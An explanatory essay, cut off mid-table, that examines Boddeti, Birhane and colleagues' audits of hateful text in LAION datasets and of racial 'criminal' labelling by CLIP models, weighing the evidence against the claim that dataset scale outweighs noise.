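# Vishnu Naresh Boddeti and the argument against "scale beats noise" in dataset curation

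## What "scale beats noise" means

Vishnu Naresh Boddeti is a computer scientist who works on fairness and privacy in computer vision. Michigan State University's page *Vishnu Boddeti* lists him as an associate professor, and his Human Analysis Lab there studies, among other things, how much less useful an AI model has to be to treat groups of people fairly. In 2023 and 2024 he co-wrote three papers with Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin), the independent researcher Vinay Prabhu and others. The papers dispute a common assumption in AI that a lot of bad material in a dataset scraped from the web is acceptable if the dataset is large enough. Their test cases come from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets of image links paired with short texts.

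- Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, a preprint from June of that year, audited the text of two LAION datasets as well as models trained on them. Boddeti is the last of four authors.
- Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reworked the dataset half and added a check of LAION's image filter. Boddeti is the fourth of five authors.
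- Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, presented in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, returned to the models and tested 14 of them. Boddeti is again the last of four.

Boddeti holds this position jointly with others. In his undated lecture slides, *Towards a Science of Trustworthy AI*, he lists the two published audits among his work on fairness but makes no argument about dataset size.

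This line of work began with *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), which Boddeti did not co-author. It examined LAION's first large release and found images and text of rape and pornography, along with racist and ethnic slurs. Google's researchers later cited that audit when they judged their image generator Imagen unsuitable for public use, and *Into the LAION's Den* reproduces the passage.

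### How the datasets and the models work

LAION builds its datasets from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION's software searches the code of those pages for images with alt-text, the short description a website attaches to an image so that a screen reader can read it aloud to a blind visitor or a search engine can index the page. The software downloads each image and drops pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. The rest go to CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one space so that matching pairs lie close together. CLIP gives each pair a score, and LAION discards every pair below a minimum score, called the similarity threshold.

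LAION-5B used a threshold of 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for all other text. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs. The 2.32 billion English pairs form a subset named LAION-2B-en. The older LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs, used a stricter threshold of 0.3, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues chose after inspecting samples by eye (*LAION-400M*, 2021). A LAION dataset is therefore already a selection, roughly the best-matching tenth of the crawled pairs. But the threshold only filters for how well the text matches the picture. LAION also ran a filter against illegal content, and it tagged other potentially offensive pairs so that users could remove or keep them.

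A CLIP-type model has two parts, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for a text. The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between its two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. In training, the model receives a batch of $N$ pairs and has to pick out, for every image, the caption that came with it. The matched caption counts as right and the other $N-1$ count as wrong. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, the paper that introduced Google's ALIGN model, define a penalty for each batch that comes to

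$$L = -\frac{\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\sigma}}{e^{s_{i1}/\sigma} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}/\sigma}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, and $\sigma$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. The fraction $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image $i$, so the penalty shrinks as $p_i$ approaches 1. A second term does the same with the probability of the true image for each caption. ALIGN's batches held 16,384 pairs. The alt-text takes the place of a hand-written label, so an alt-text that does not describe its image is a wrong label.

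After training, the model can sort images into categories described only in text, by checking whether a picture is closer to "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and they often use its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to judge the quality of a training set.

### The claim at its strongest

Before ALIGN, builders of image-text datasets tended to clean heavily. Conceptual Captions, a well-known example, had only about 3 million pairs after filtering and post-processing. For ALIGN, Jia and colleagues followed the same collection method but relaxed most of the cleaning, which they describe as trading quality for scale, and ended up with 1.8 billion pairs. They wrote that the scale of this corpus "can make up for its noise". ALIGN reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.2% for CLIP, for which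 OpenAI had gathered 400 million pairs around a list of frequent concepts from Wikipedia.

The direct evidence for the claim is a small experiment late in the paper. Jia and colleagues trained the same model four times, on random samples of 3, 6 and 12 million ALIGN pairs and on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions. They measured how often the model ranked the right caption first for an image and the right image first for a caption, both on the MSCOCO test set, and how often an ImageNet picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category.

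| Training data | Right caption first (%) | Right image first (%) | ImageNet neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |

At equal size, the cleaned data performed much better. Doubling the noisy sample closed much of the gap, and at four times the size the noisy data did better on all three measures. One cleaned pair was thus worth between two and four raw ones. If raw pairs cost almost nothing and cleaning is slow and expensive, it makes sense to collect more raw pairs instead of cleaning them.

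It also makes sense that scale should help, because wrong captions that follow no pattern pull the model in different directions and their effects largely cancel out over many examples, while the correct captions for a motorcycle wheel keep pulling it the same way. But the gains taper off. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on all of ALIGN's data instead of a tenth of it, its ImageNet neighbour score rose only from 68.8% to 69.3%.

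### The critics' label and their objections

Critics of this reasoning, not Google, call it "scale beats noise". Birhane and colleagues used the phrase in their June 2023 preprint and kept it in the NeurIPS paper. It is a fair enough shorthand for the ALIGN abstract, but it can be read more broadly than the Google team intended. The team used "noise" to mean captions that fail to describe their images, and they judged whether scale made up for it by benchmark scores. They removed pornographic images and any alt-text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080". They closed by warning that harmful alt-text could reinforce harms and that the data might need balancing to avoid stereotypes.

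The joint paper *Into the LAION's Den* objects to the assumption that caption errors could "somehow" average out through correct captions elsewhere in the dataset. It also objects that the argument treats careful selection by hand, which the paper regards as part of building a dataset properly, as a "costly burden" that size can remove. The paper notes that the ALIGN experiment rests on data Google never released, and that nobody had repeated the experiment to see whether the ratios hold. It adds that the experiment tracked only retrieval and ImageNet scores, so it could not have detected harm to the people in the pictures.

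Some of these objections are stronger than others. Errors without a pattern do seem to come close to averaging out, and the table above is hard to explain otherwise. The complaint about replication is fair for the exact ratio, which comes from one model and one cleaned dataset. A gap that matters more in practice is that Jia and colleagues only compared a large raw dataset with a small clean one. A company that already holds 1.8 billion pairs could also throw away the worst of them and train on the rest, which the experiment did not cover.

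### Caption noise and harmful content

Averaging does not work at all for harmful content, which is hateful, sexual, illegal or demeaning material that may match its image well. Caption noise is different because it is alt-text that does not describe its image, and its errors follow no common pattern.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 captioned images of people from a certain group. In 300 of the captions (30%) the text is junk, one random word each from a stock of 3,000, and in 30 (3%) it is the same insult. Most of the junk words do not occur at all. If the dataset grows a thousandfold in the same proportions, each junk word appears in only about 100 of the million captions, or 0.01%, while the insult appears in 30,000, which is still 3%. Junk as a whole is ten times as common as the insult, but the insult is 300 times as common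 as any one junk word. The extra data has not diluted the insult. If anything, it has made the link between group and insult easier to learn, because chance now plays a smaller part in the counts.

A real model does not count words in this way. The illustration also assumes that the insult's share stays constant as the dataset grows, but Birhane and colleagues found that the share of hateful text was about 12% higher in the larger LAION dataset than in the smaller one. In practice, the two kinds of bad data are harder to separate. File names and search keywords are junk that follows a pattern, and an insult under an unrelated picture is both noise and harmful.

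The distinction still matters for filtering, since a filter against one kind may do nothing about the other. ALIGN's rule against widely shared alt-texts catches junk repeated word for word, but it would miss an insult whose wording varies slightly each time. A similarity threshold helps even less, because it removes captions that do not fit their images. A demeaning caption that CLIP scores as a good fit stays in the dataset, so the better-matched data can be just as hateful as before.

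### Filtering against sheer size

Leaving harm aside, the claim still has to hold on its own ground, which is accuracy. Researchers usually describe the effect of dataset size with a power law, which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, write as

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the amount of data and $f(x)$ the error rate. The first term shrinks as data grows, more slowly each time. The second, $\varepsilon$, is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower. In an appendix to *Into the LAION's Den*, the authors trace much of the faith in dataset scaling to a sketch of such a curve that Baidu researchers drew in 2017, and they note that the sketch attributed the floor partly to mislabelled data. On that account a bigger scrape and a cleaner one do different jobs, and it becomes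 an empirical question which of them pays better.

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison missing from the ALIGN paper, using open data. Several of them were LAION members, so the study was not hostile. They fixed the model, the training code and the computing budget, and varied only the data. Their pool held 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, after a safety filter flagged about 19% of the downloaded pairs as explicit or otherwise unsafe. Training each model at this scale used 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so a smaller dataset meant more passes over the same pairs.

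| Selection from the pool | Pairs | ImageNet, zero-shot (%) | Average score, 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's filtering recipe | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Best-matching 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Same 30%, only images resembling ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 66.3 |

A model trained on about a ninth of the pool beat one trained on the whole pool by almost seven percentage points on ImageNet. The winning recipe has an advantage on that test because it favours pictures that resemble the test images, and it did slightly worse than LAION's recipe at retrieving images and captions. The plain cut at 30% has no such advantage and still gained four points over the whole pool. Size alone also made little difference between LAION's own releases. Using the same model and amount of compute, Gadre and colleagues report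 73.1% for LAION-2B-en and 72.8% for LAION-400M, which is less than a fifth as large.

Size still matters. When Gadre and colleagues drew subsets at random, larger ones were always better. When they selected by CLIP score, accuracy peaked at around 30% of the pool and fell with stricter cuts. In the smallest version of the benchmark, where the pool held only 12.8 million pairs, the recipe that won at full size lost to the plain 30% cut. Strict filtering needs a large pool, so a big scrape is useful even to someone who plans to discard most of it. Google had already moved in this direction. For the image-language model in *PaLI* (2022), it gathered about 10 billion images and trained on only the best-matching tenth of the pairs.

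Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind then increased the dataset size by another factor of ten, to 100 billion pairs. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality filter, and compared the full set with random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. All models trained on the same number of examples, so they saw each pair in the smaller sets more often. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on standard benchmarks (p = 0.9). The largest model's zero-shot error on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%, while its error in finding the right caption on MSCOCO rose from 42.0% to 42.5%.

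Results were different on tests with more varied material. In one, a model sees a few examples and then has to work out where in the world a photograph of household items comes from. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a mid-sized model. Results also improved for languages with little presence online, such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web. Filtering by CLIP score, by contrast, reduced the cultural diversity of the data, because it discards a disproportionate share of material from outside the Western mainstream. Filtering for accuracy on ImageNet may therefore worsen performance in areas that ImageNet does not measure.

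On accuracy, the ALIGN claim holds in a narrower form than its abstract suggests. Selection beats raw size on the usual benchmarks for the same computing budget, while the extra billions of examples improve coverage of rare things. That result gives reason to doubt that a small amount of hateful text will have no effect in a sufficiently large dataset. If a model can learn Telugu from such a small share of the web, it can presumably learn an insult that is just as rare, although Wang and colleagues removed harmful images before training, so their results do not settle the point.

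## Does the share of hateful text rise as a dataset grows?

Birhane and colleagues counted hateful text in about a third of one percent of the alt-texts in LAION's English data, and the share was higher in the larger of the two datasets they examined. Their text audit is the main evidence that growth makes a dataset worse. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper report the same rates.

LAION distributes LAION-400M as 32 files and LAION-2B-en as 128, and each file should be a random sample of its dataset. The authors drew 100,000 alt-texts from every file, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They ran these through pysentimiento, a free package that classifies short texts by sentiment, emotion, irony and hate. Its hate-speech classifier gives separate probabilities that a text is hateful, that it targets a specific person, and that it is aggressive.

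From these scores the authors compute what they call the Hate Content Rate, or HCR. For a cut-off $t$ and a sample of $N$ alt-texts it is

$$\mathrm{HCR}(t) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(p_i > t)$$

where $p_i$ is the score of text $i$, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the score exceeds the cut-off and 0 if it does not. HCR is therefore the percentage of texts that the classifier flags. The authors calculate it for each score separately and also for the highest of the three, so that a text counts if any score is above the cut-off. The table shows this combined measure at a cut-off of 0.5. The last two rows extend the rates to the full datasets, using the preprint's figure for LAION-2B-en and, for LAION-400M, the size that Cherti (2023) lists in *Reproducible Scaling Laws*.

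| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-texts scored | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| HCR | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292 to 0.304% | 0.341 to 0.347% |
| Pairs in the full dataset | 407 million | 2.32 billion |
| Flagged texts at that rate | about 1.2 million | about 8.0 million |

The two rates are the same to three decimal places when only the hate score is used, so hardly any text is counted solely because of the other two scores.

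### Rate and count

The reported increase of 12.26% is cautious because it compares the top of LAION-400M's interval with the bottom of LAION-2B-en's. The best estimates, 0.298% and 0.344%, differ by about 15%. The gap is 0.046 percentage points, or 46 more flagged texts in every 100,000.

The number of flagged texts grew much more than the rate. LAION-2B-en has 5.7 times as many pairs as LAION-400M and about 6.6 times as many flagged texts. If the rate had stayed at 0.298%, the larger dataset would still contain 6.9 million flagged texts. Of the 6.8 million additional flagged texts, about 5.7 million come from size alone and only 1.1 million from the higher rate. The case against "scale beats noise" requires only that the rate not fall, and nothing in the audit suggests that it did.

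A 2023 press release from the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a senior fellow, confuses the rate of hateful text with the number of hateful texts. It correctly gives a rate nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset, but later describes this as "12% more instances of hate". Twelve percent more instances would be less than 1.4 million flagged texts, while the actual estimate is about 8 million. The NeurIPS paper by Birhane and colleagues makes a smaller error. It puts the number in LAION-2B-en at 7.9 to 8.6 million, but the upper end of its interval, 0.347% of 2.32 billion, is only about 8.05 million.

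### What the classifier counts as hate

All these figures depend on how pysentimiento classifies text. According to its model card, *Hate Speech detection in English*, the developers trained the classifier on HatEval, a collection of tweets, starting from a language model also trained on tweets. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) describe how they built HatEval in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. Its English part has 13,000 tweets, which people labelled only for hate against women and immigrants. The team found many of these tweets by searching for words such as "migrant" and "refugee" or the hashtag #buildthatwall. They also raised the share of hateful tweets to about 42%, from about 10% in their original collection.

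Alt-texts are a different kind of writing from tweets and are hateful far less often. When hateful text is this rare, a large share of the texts that even a good classifier flags can be harmless. If it wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, about 100 of the 298 texts flagged per 100,000 in LAION-400M would be mistakes.

The preprint prints five alt-texts with their scores. A headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroy American jobs scores 0.902 for hate. Some readers would call it xenophobic, but it is also ordinary partisan politics, and a classifier that learned from tweets about the border wall may be reacting to the topic. Two captions from pornography score 0.934 and 0.983. These scores are easier to defend, since both captions describe rough treatment of women and HatEval's examples of hate include a crude sexual message. The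 last two alt-texts are a joke about ugly trousers and a T-shirt slogan. Neither reaches 0.5 for hate, but one does for aggression and the other for targeting a person, so the combined measure counts both.

The classifier probably also misses a good deal of hateful text. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which Black people, Muslims and trans people are among the most frequent targets of hate, but HatEval's labels cover hate against these groups only where it overlaps with hate against women or immigrants. Pérez, Rajngewerc and colleagues (2021), who developed the *pysentimiento* package, checked for unequal treatment of demographic groups only in emotion detection, the one task for which they found suitable test data. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no research on how well the classifier works on different varieties of English.

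The figure of 0.3% is therefore a weak estimate of how much hate the datasets contain. The comparison between them is more reliable, because the same classifier, with the same faults, scored both. It would be misleading only if the larger dataset had a larger share of texts that the classifier wrongly flags. That is possible, since the gap is just 46 texts in 100,000 and a slightly larger share of news about immigration might account for some of it. More pornography could also raise the rate, and whether that counts as more hate depends on the definition of hate.

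Birhane and colleagues report that the larger dataset has the higher rate at every cut-off, for all three scores. This answers the objection that 0.5 is arbitrary, but not the worry that the classifier confuses a topic with hate, since the immigration headline would also pass a cut-off of 0.9. They also ask others to repeat the count with different classifiers, and their preprint lists several candidates, including Detoxify, HateSonar and the Perspective API. They published their data on the 16 million texts for this purpose. If classifiers trained on different data showed the same gap, the worry about topics would largely disappear.

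Another of their checks compares hate rates file by file. The average rate is higher across the 128 files of LAION-2B-en than across the 32 files of LAION-400M, and a statistical test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 2 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The rates for single files overlap, ranging from 0.26% to 0.33% in the smaller dataset and from 0.297% to 0.382% in the larger one. The check uses the same 16 million texts, divided up differently, so the 160 files are not separate confirmations. With 100,000 texts per file, chance alone would spread the rates over roughly these ranges. The check does establish that LAION shuffled its files well and that the samples represent their datasets. There is little doubt that the rate of flagged text rose between these two datasets. The rate of hateful text probably rose too, but that conclusion rests on one classifier.

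### Two datasets and a lower threshold

The preprint *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* compares two datasets, which are too few to establish a law because any number of curves pass through two points. At 100 billion pairs, the size that Wang and colleagues later tested, a power law through the two measured rates gives an HCR of about 0.47%, while a straight line gives 2.7%. If the rise from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en was a one-off, the rate stays at 0.34%.

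The rise could be a one-off, because LAION lowered its similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two releases. Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause. They quote LAION's earlier explanation that 0.28 or 0.29 had also seemed fine in many cases but that it chose 0.3 to be conservative. They suspect that LAION later relaxed the threshold to get past five billion pairs, which is a guess about motive. Their other hypothesis is that the larger collection drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. They also did not remove duplicates, which make up nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en according to research they cite. If hateful captions are copied around the web more or less often than others, that would also affect the rate.

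A lower threshold does not necessarily let in more hate, because the similarity score only measures how well text and image match. Pairs that score between 0.28 and 0.30 may or may not come disproportionately from spam and pornography sites. LAION's files list the score of every pair, so anyone with the data could check by removing all pairs below 0.30 from the LAION-2B-en sample and counting again. If the gap closed, the threshold would be the likely explanation, and if it remained, the choice of web pages would become the more likely one.

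Size by itself cannot raise the share of hateful text. A random tenth of LAION-2B-en has the same share as the whole, apart from chance. The share changes only if the added pairs differ from the existing ones, for example because the builders accept worse image-text matches or turn to worse websites. The authors could reply that this is how scaling works in practice, because the good material runs out first and a target of several billion pairs pushes builders to lower their standards. That seems to me a plausible description of many scraping projects, but it is a claim about how people build datasets, and a team that expanded its crawl without lowering its standards might see no rise.

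Birhane made a stronger claim in Mozilla's press release, saying that scale "only degrades the datasets further". The audit supports this only for the step from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en, and only for one aspect of quality. It does not show that growing the dataset again would have the same effect. More data also has benefits, such as the better coverage of rare languages that Wang and colleagues measured.

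Birhane and colleagues' warning about extrapolation holds up better. Applying LAION-400M's rate to LAION-2B-en predicts at most 7.1 million flagged texts, about 0.87 million fewer than the lowest estimate from LAION-2B-en itself. Birhane and colleagues suggest that the structure of the web explains the gap, because linked pages resemble each other and pairs are therefore not independent draws. A simpler explanation is that LAION-400M was not a random sample of LAION-2B-en. LAION selected it separately and under a stricter rule, so a confidence interval for its rate, however narrow, doesn't apply to LAION-2B-en. Under either explanation, an audit of a smaller related dataset can't replace an audit of the one a developer will use.

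### What LAION's image filter leaves in

LAION tags offensive material with a classifier that scores each image, without its text, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION recommends discarding images that score 0.5 or higher, and it reports 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images. For the NeurIPS paper, Birhane and colleagues tested whether this filter also catches hateful text. They used only LAION-2B-en, because LAION-400M has three coarse safety labels instead of scores.

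Among pairs with an unsafe image, 6.25% had text that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, meaning a score above 0.5. Among pairs with a safe image it was 0.24%. Hateful text is thus about 26 times as common next to images that the filter rejects, and the filter does some good. But the safe group is so much larger that most of the hateful text is in it. Take 100,000 pairs and suppose that the filter flags 2% of them:

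- The 2,000 flagged pairs contain about 125 hateful texts, which the filter removes.
- The 98,000 remaining pairs contain about 235, which stay in the dataset. That is 65% of the total.

55% of the hateful texts survive if the filter flags 3%. The audit's overall rate of 0.344% implies that the filter flags slightly less than 2%, in which case nearly 70% survive.

Among the samples that passed the image filter, the authors found descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures. An image filter cannot catch such text, and LAION did not design its filter to. The authors recommend filtering text and images together, which is sensible, though a text filter would add its classifier's errors. Pysentimiento with a cut-off of 0.5, for example, would delete the headline about immigration and taxes along with the abuse.

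### Harm in the pairing of text and image

HCR covers the text and LAION's filter covers the image, but some harm appears only when the two are examined together. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined both for nearly all of the smaller dataset, about 376 million pairs whose images they could still download in 2022. Their software located almost 200 million people in the images and labelled each by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity. People labelled as male, as Black or as Middle Eastern were more strongly linked to crime-related content and negative sentiment than expected by chance.

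The race labels are rough. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, two human annotators scored 0.654 with each other, and the software scored 0.638 with them. Such errors probably obscure differences between groups more often than they create them, but they make the exact size of any link uncertain.

Girrbach and colleagues studied one dataset, so their work cannot confirm or refute a rise in hateful text with size. They did find that captions mentioning criminals accompany the faces of one group more often than another's. HCR would miss this pattern, because such a caption need not be hateful and a hate-speech classifier may be right not to flag it. The damage comes from the difference in frequency, which was already present in LAION-400M, the smaller dataset with the stricter threshold. A model trained to match images with captions can learn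 this association.

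## Does more training data make a model more prejudiced?

Birhane and colleagues found that, when trained on more data, one large model labelled Black faces "criminal" far more often, while two smaller models labelled Black men "criminal" less often. The June 2023 preprint reported only on the large model. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, the FAccT paper published a year later, added the smaller models and narrowed the claim. Boddeti's Michigan State colleague Sepehr Dehdashtian joined as a co-author for that paper.

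### How the portrait test works

Both audits use the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits of 597 people: 197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. The sitters gave consent, received payment and chose their race and gender from a fixed list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt, and the audits use only the pictures with neutral expressions, so a model gets little information besides the face.

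The test has four steps:

1. The authors write eight captions of the form "A photo of a ...", ending in human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. The last seven labels come from a bias test in OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The authors added "human being".
2. The model scores each portrait against each caption by cosine similarity, as in any zero-shot classification.
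3. The authors multiply the eight similarities for a portrait by 100 and convert them into probabilities with softmax, the function that also gives the probabilities $p_i$ in the training penalty.
4. The authors count how often each label comes first.

The factor of 100 magnifies small gaps between similarities. If there are only two labels, with similarities of 0.25 and 0.23, the factor turns the difference of 0.02 into 2, which makes the first label $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. The first gets 88% and the second 12%. Without the factor, the split would be 50.5% to 49.5%. A score of 88% for "criminal" can therefore reflect a very small difference in similarity. The factor does not change which label scores highest, so the counts below do not depend on it.

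### The result for one large model

For the preprint, Birhane and colleagues focused on ViT-L/14, the largest design for which they had versions trained on both LAION datasets. It has about 428 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. The 14 in its name means that it divides images into squares 14 pixels wide. The researchers also tested OpenAI's model of this design, whose training data OpenAI never released.

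| How often the label came first (%) | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Criminal", Black men | 20.4 | 14.0 | 77.4 |
| "Criminal", Black women | 22.1 | 21.2 | 41.3 |
| "Human being", all portraits | 13.4 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 75.3 | 73.9 | 75.4 |

With more LAION data, the model's ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, but it also labeled Black men "criminal" more than five times as often. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have missed the second change. That is a good reason to measure more than accuracy, whatever caused the change.

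In the FAccT paper's breakdown by group, "criminal" rose by 63 points among Black men and "suspicious person" fell by 65, while "human being" rose by 1. The model trained on less data had therefore already given at least 79% of them one of the first two labels. Most of the rise in "criminal" is a switch from one demeaning label to another, although "criminal" is the harsher accusation.

Portraits of Black men also account for little of the halving in the "human being" label. Its rate fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latinas and 15 for Black women, and rose by 50 for Asian men. The model did get worse at choosing the one acceptable label, mostly because it chose it less often for women.

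### Two smaller models moved the other way

For the FAccT paper, Birhane and colleagues tested 14 checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP. Only three designs among them, ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, are available at both data sizes. The two ViT-B designs have about 150 million parameters each. The table gives the percentage of each group for which "criminal" came first, with LAION-400M on the left of each arrow and LAION-2B-en on the right.

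| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89.0 → 49.5 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino men | 84.1 → 38.5 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White men | 62.6 → 26.9 | 89.2 → 33.3 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
| Black women | 43.8 → 32.7 | 81.5 → 8.2 | 21.2 → 41.3 |
| White women | 12.8 → 21.1 | 9.4 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 23.3 |

The increases of "65% and 69%" that the abstract reports for Black and Latino men in the large model are percentage points. The label became about six times as common for Black men and 37 times as common for Latino men. The decreases of 20% and 47% that the abstract reports for the smaller models are also percentage points, and they apply only to ViT-B/32.

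"Human being" became more common for every group in both smaller models. Weighted by group size, its overall rate rose by about 40 points in ViT-B/16 and 22 in ViT-B/32, but fell by 9 in ViT-L/14. The authors still conclude that the labelling of Black and Latino men as criminals gets worse as the training data grows, though their figures support this for one of the three model designs.

In the smaller models, however, the relative gap between Black and White men grew with more data. In ViT-B/32, the label "criminal" was 1.1 times as common for Black men as for White men at the smaller data size and 2.4 times as common at the larger one. In ViT-B/16, the ratio rose from 1.4 to 1.8. The label nonetheless became rarer among men in both models. In ViT-L/14, it became more common among men and the gap widened from 4 to 16 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.3. Whether a model became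 more prejudiced therefore depends on whether prejudice is measured by how common the label is or by how unequally it is applied, and on whether that inequality is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

Another complication is that the figures for the smaller models seem to be averages over several checkpoints. The portraits include 93 Black men, and 89.0% of 93 is not a whole number, but 89.0% matches 331 out of 372 (four times 93), which fits an average over four checkpoints. Two of the four listed LAION-400M checkpoints of the ViT-B/16 type belong to an enlarged variant with no LAION-2B-en version. The breakdown by group seems to use single checkpoints instead. It also shows a fall for Black men, by 31 points in ViT-B/16 and 19 in ViT-B/32. For Black women in ViT-B/16, it shows a rise of 9.6 points, whereas the averaged figures show a fall of 11, so the direction for that group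 is uncertain.

### Does the choice of labels produce the result?

Softmax divides 100% among the eight labels, seven of which are insulting. The eighth, "a human being", is an odd caption for a portrait, since people seldom describe photographs that way. Even if none of the labels fits a portrait, one of them still ranks first. Three of the labels also mean nearly the same thing. Because the portraits are so alike, a slight shift in the vector for "criminal" relative to "suspicious person" could change the top label for dozens of faces at once.

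OpenAI's researchers had already seen how much the list of labels affects the results. They tested CLIP with the seven offensive labels and 14 neutral ones, one for each combination of race and gender in the FairFace collection of portraits. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that far fewer people under 20 received a crime-related or animal label when the researchers added the label "child".

Gadre and colleagues used a similar list, with the neutral labels included, to test the two best models from their DataComp study. The models assigned animal labels to at most 0.2% of any FairFace group. Crime-related labels remained common, but the groups ranked in a different order. The model trained only on filtered web data assigned them most often to White faces (24.3%) and least often to Black faces (4.4%). The other model, which was also trained on four outside datasets, assigned them most often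 to Southeast Asian faces (35.3%) and at similar rates to Black (18.4%) and White (16.8%) faces.

The first of these models was trained on images with blurred faces, which makes its results hard to compare with the others. The labels may also affect the results, because if captions seldom mention that a person is white, a model will match a White face only weakly to "white man" and more easily choose "criminal" instead. DataComp's tests do not compare data sizes, but they show that models still choose harmful labels when neutral ones are available, and that the worst-affected group varies.

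Birhane and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. In both papers they concede that the models are brittle enough to allow "trivially flipping the results" by changing the labels, the word for "human being", the sentence template or the model design. In the preprint they named ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 as designs that might do so, and in the FAccT paper they found that they did. They reply that they did not go looking for a bad result. They copied the labels from OpenAI's paper and the procedure from OpenCLIP's official example code, chose an easy set of portraits, and still found serious harm.

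The reply is convincing as a warning to users. Someone who downloads ViT-L/14 and follows the instructions could easily build a system that behaves like this. The reply is less convincing as support for the claim that dataset scaling directly causes the harm, because following standard instructions does not isolate the effect of the data.

### What else differs between the models

Birhane and colleagues compared models that others had trained, and those models differ in more than their data. The ViT-L/14 model for LAION-2B-en trained on 32 billion examples, counting repeats, according to its checkpoint name. The LAION-400M version made 32 passes over its dataset, or about 13 billion examples. The model with more data therefore also trained about two and a half times as long. Birhane and colleagues list batch size, the number of passes and the software that splits text into units as other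 possible influences.

Chance may also have affected the results, because each design was trained only once or twice on each dataset. After another run on the same data, a model might rank "criminal" and "suspicious person" differently. It would be just as risky to conclude that large models become more prejudiced with more data and small ones less, because ViT-L/14 is the only large design in the comparison and it also cuts images into smaller squares than the other two.

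### Later comparisons of data size

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared many of the same released models using different photographs and labels. They varied model size, data size and data source separately, and recorded how often a model ranked a harmful label first and how unevenly that label fell on different groups. They measured unevenness as skew, the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. The table gives the average skew between races for crime labels in models trained on LAION. PATA is a set of about 5,000 pictures of people in everyday scenes.

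| Model and photographs | Skew, 400 million → 2 billion pairs | Share given a crime label |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 1.64 → 1.30 | 6% → 5% |
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 2.76 → 4.02 | 3% → 3% |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 0.69 → 1.34 | 8% → 7% |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 2.18 → 4.64 | 8% → 7% |

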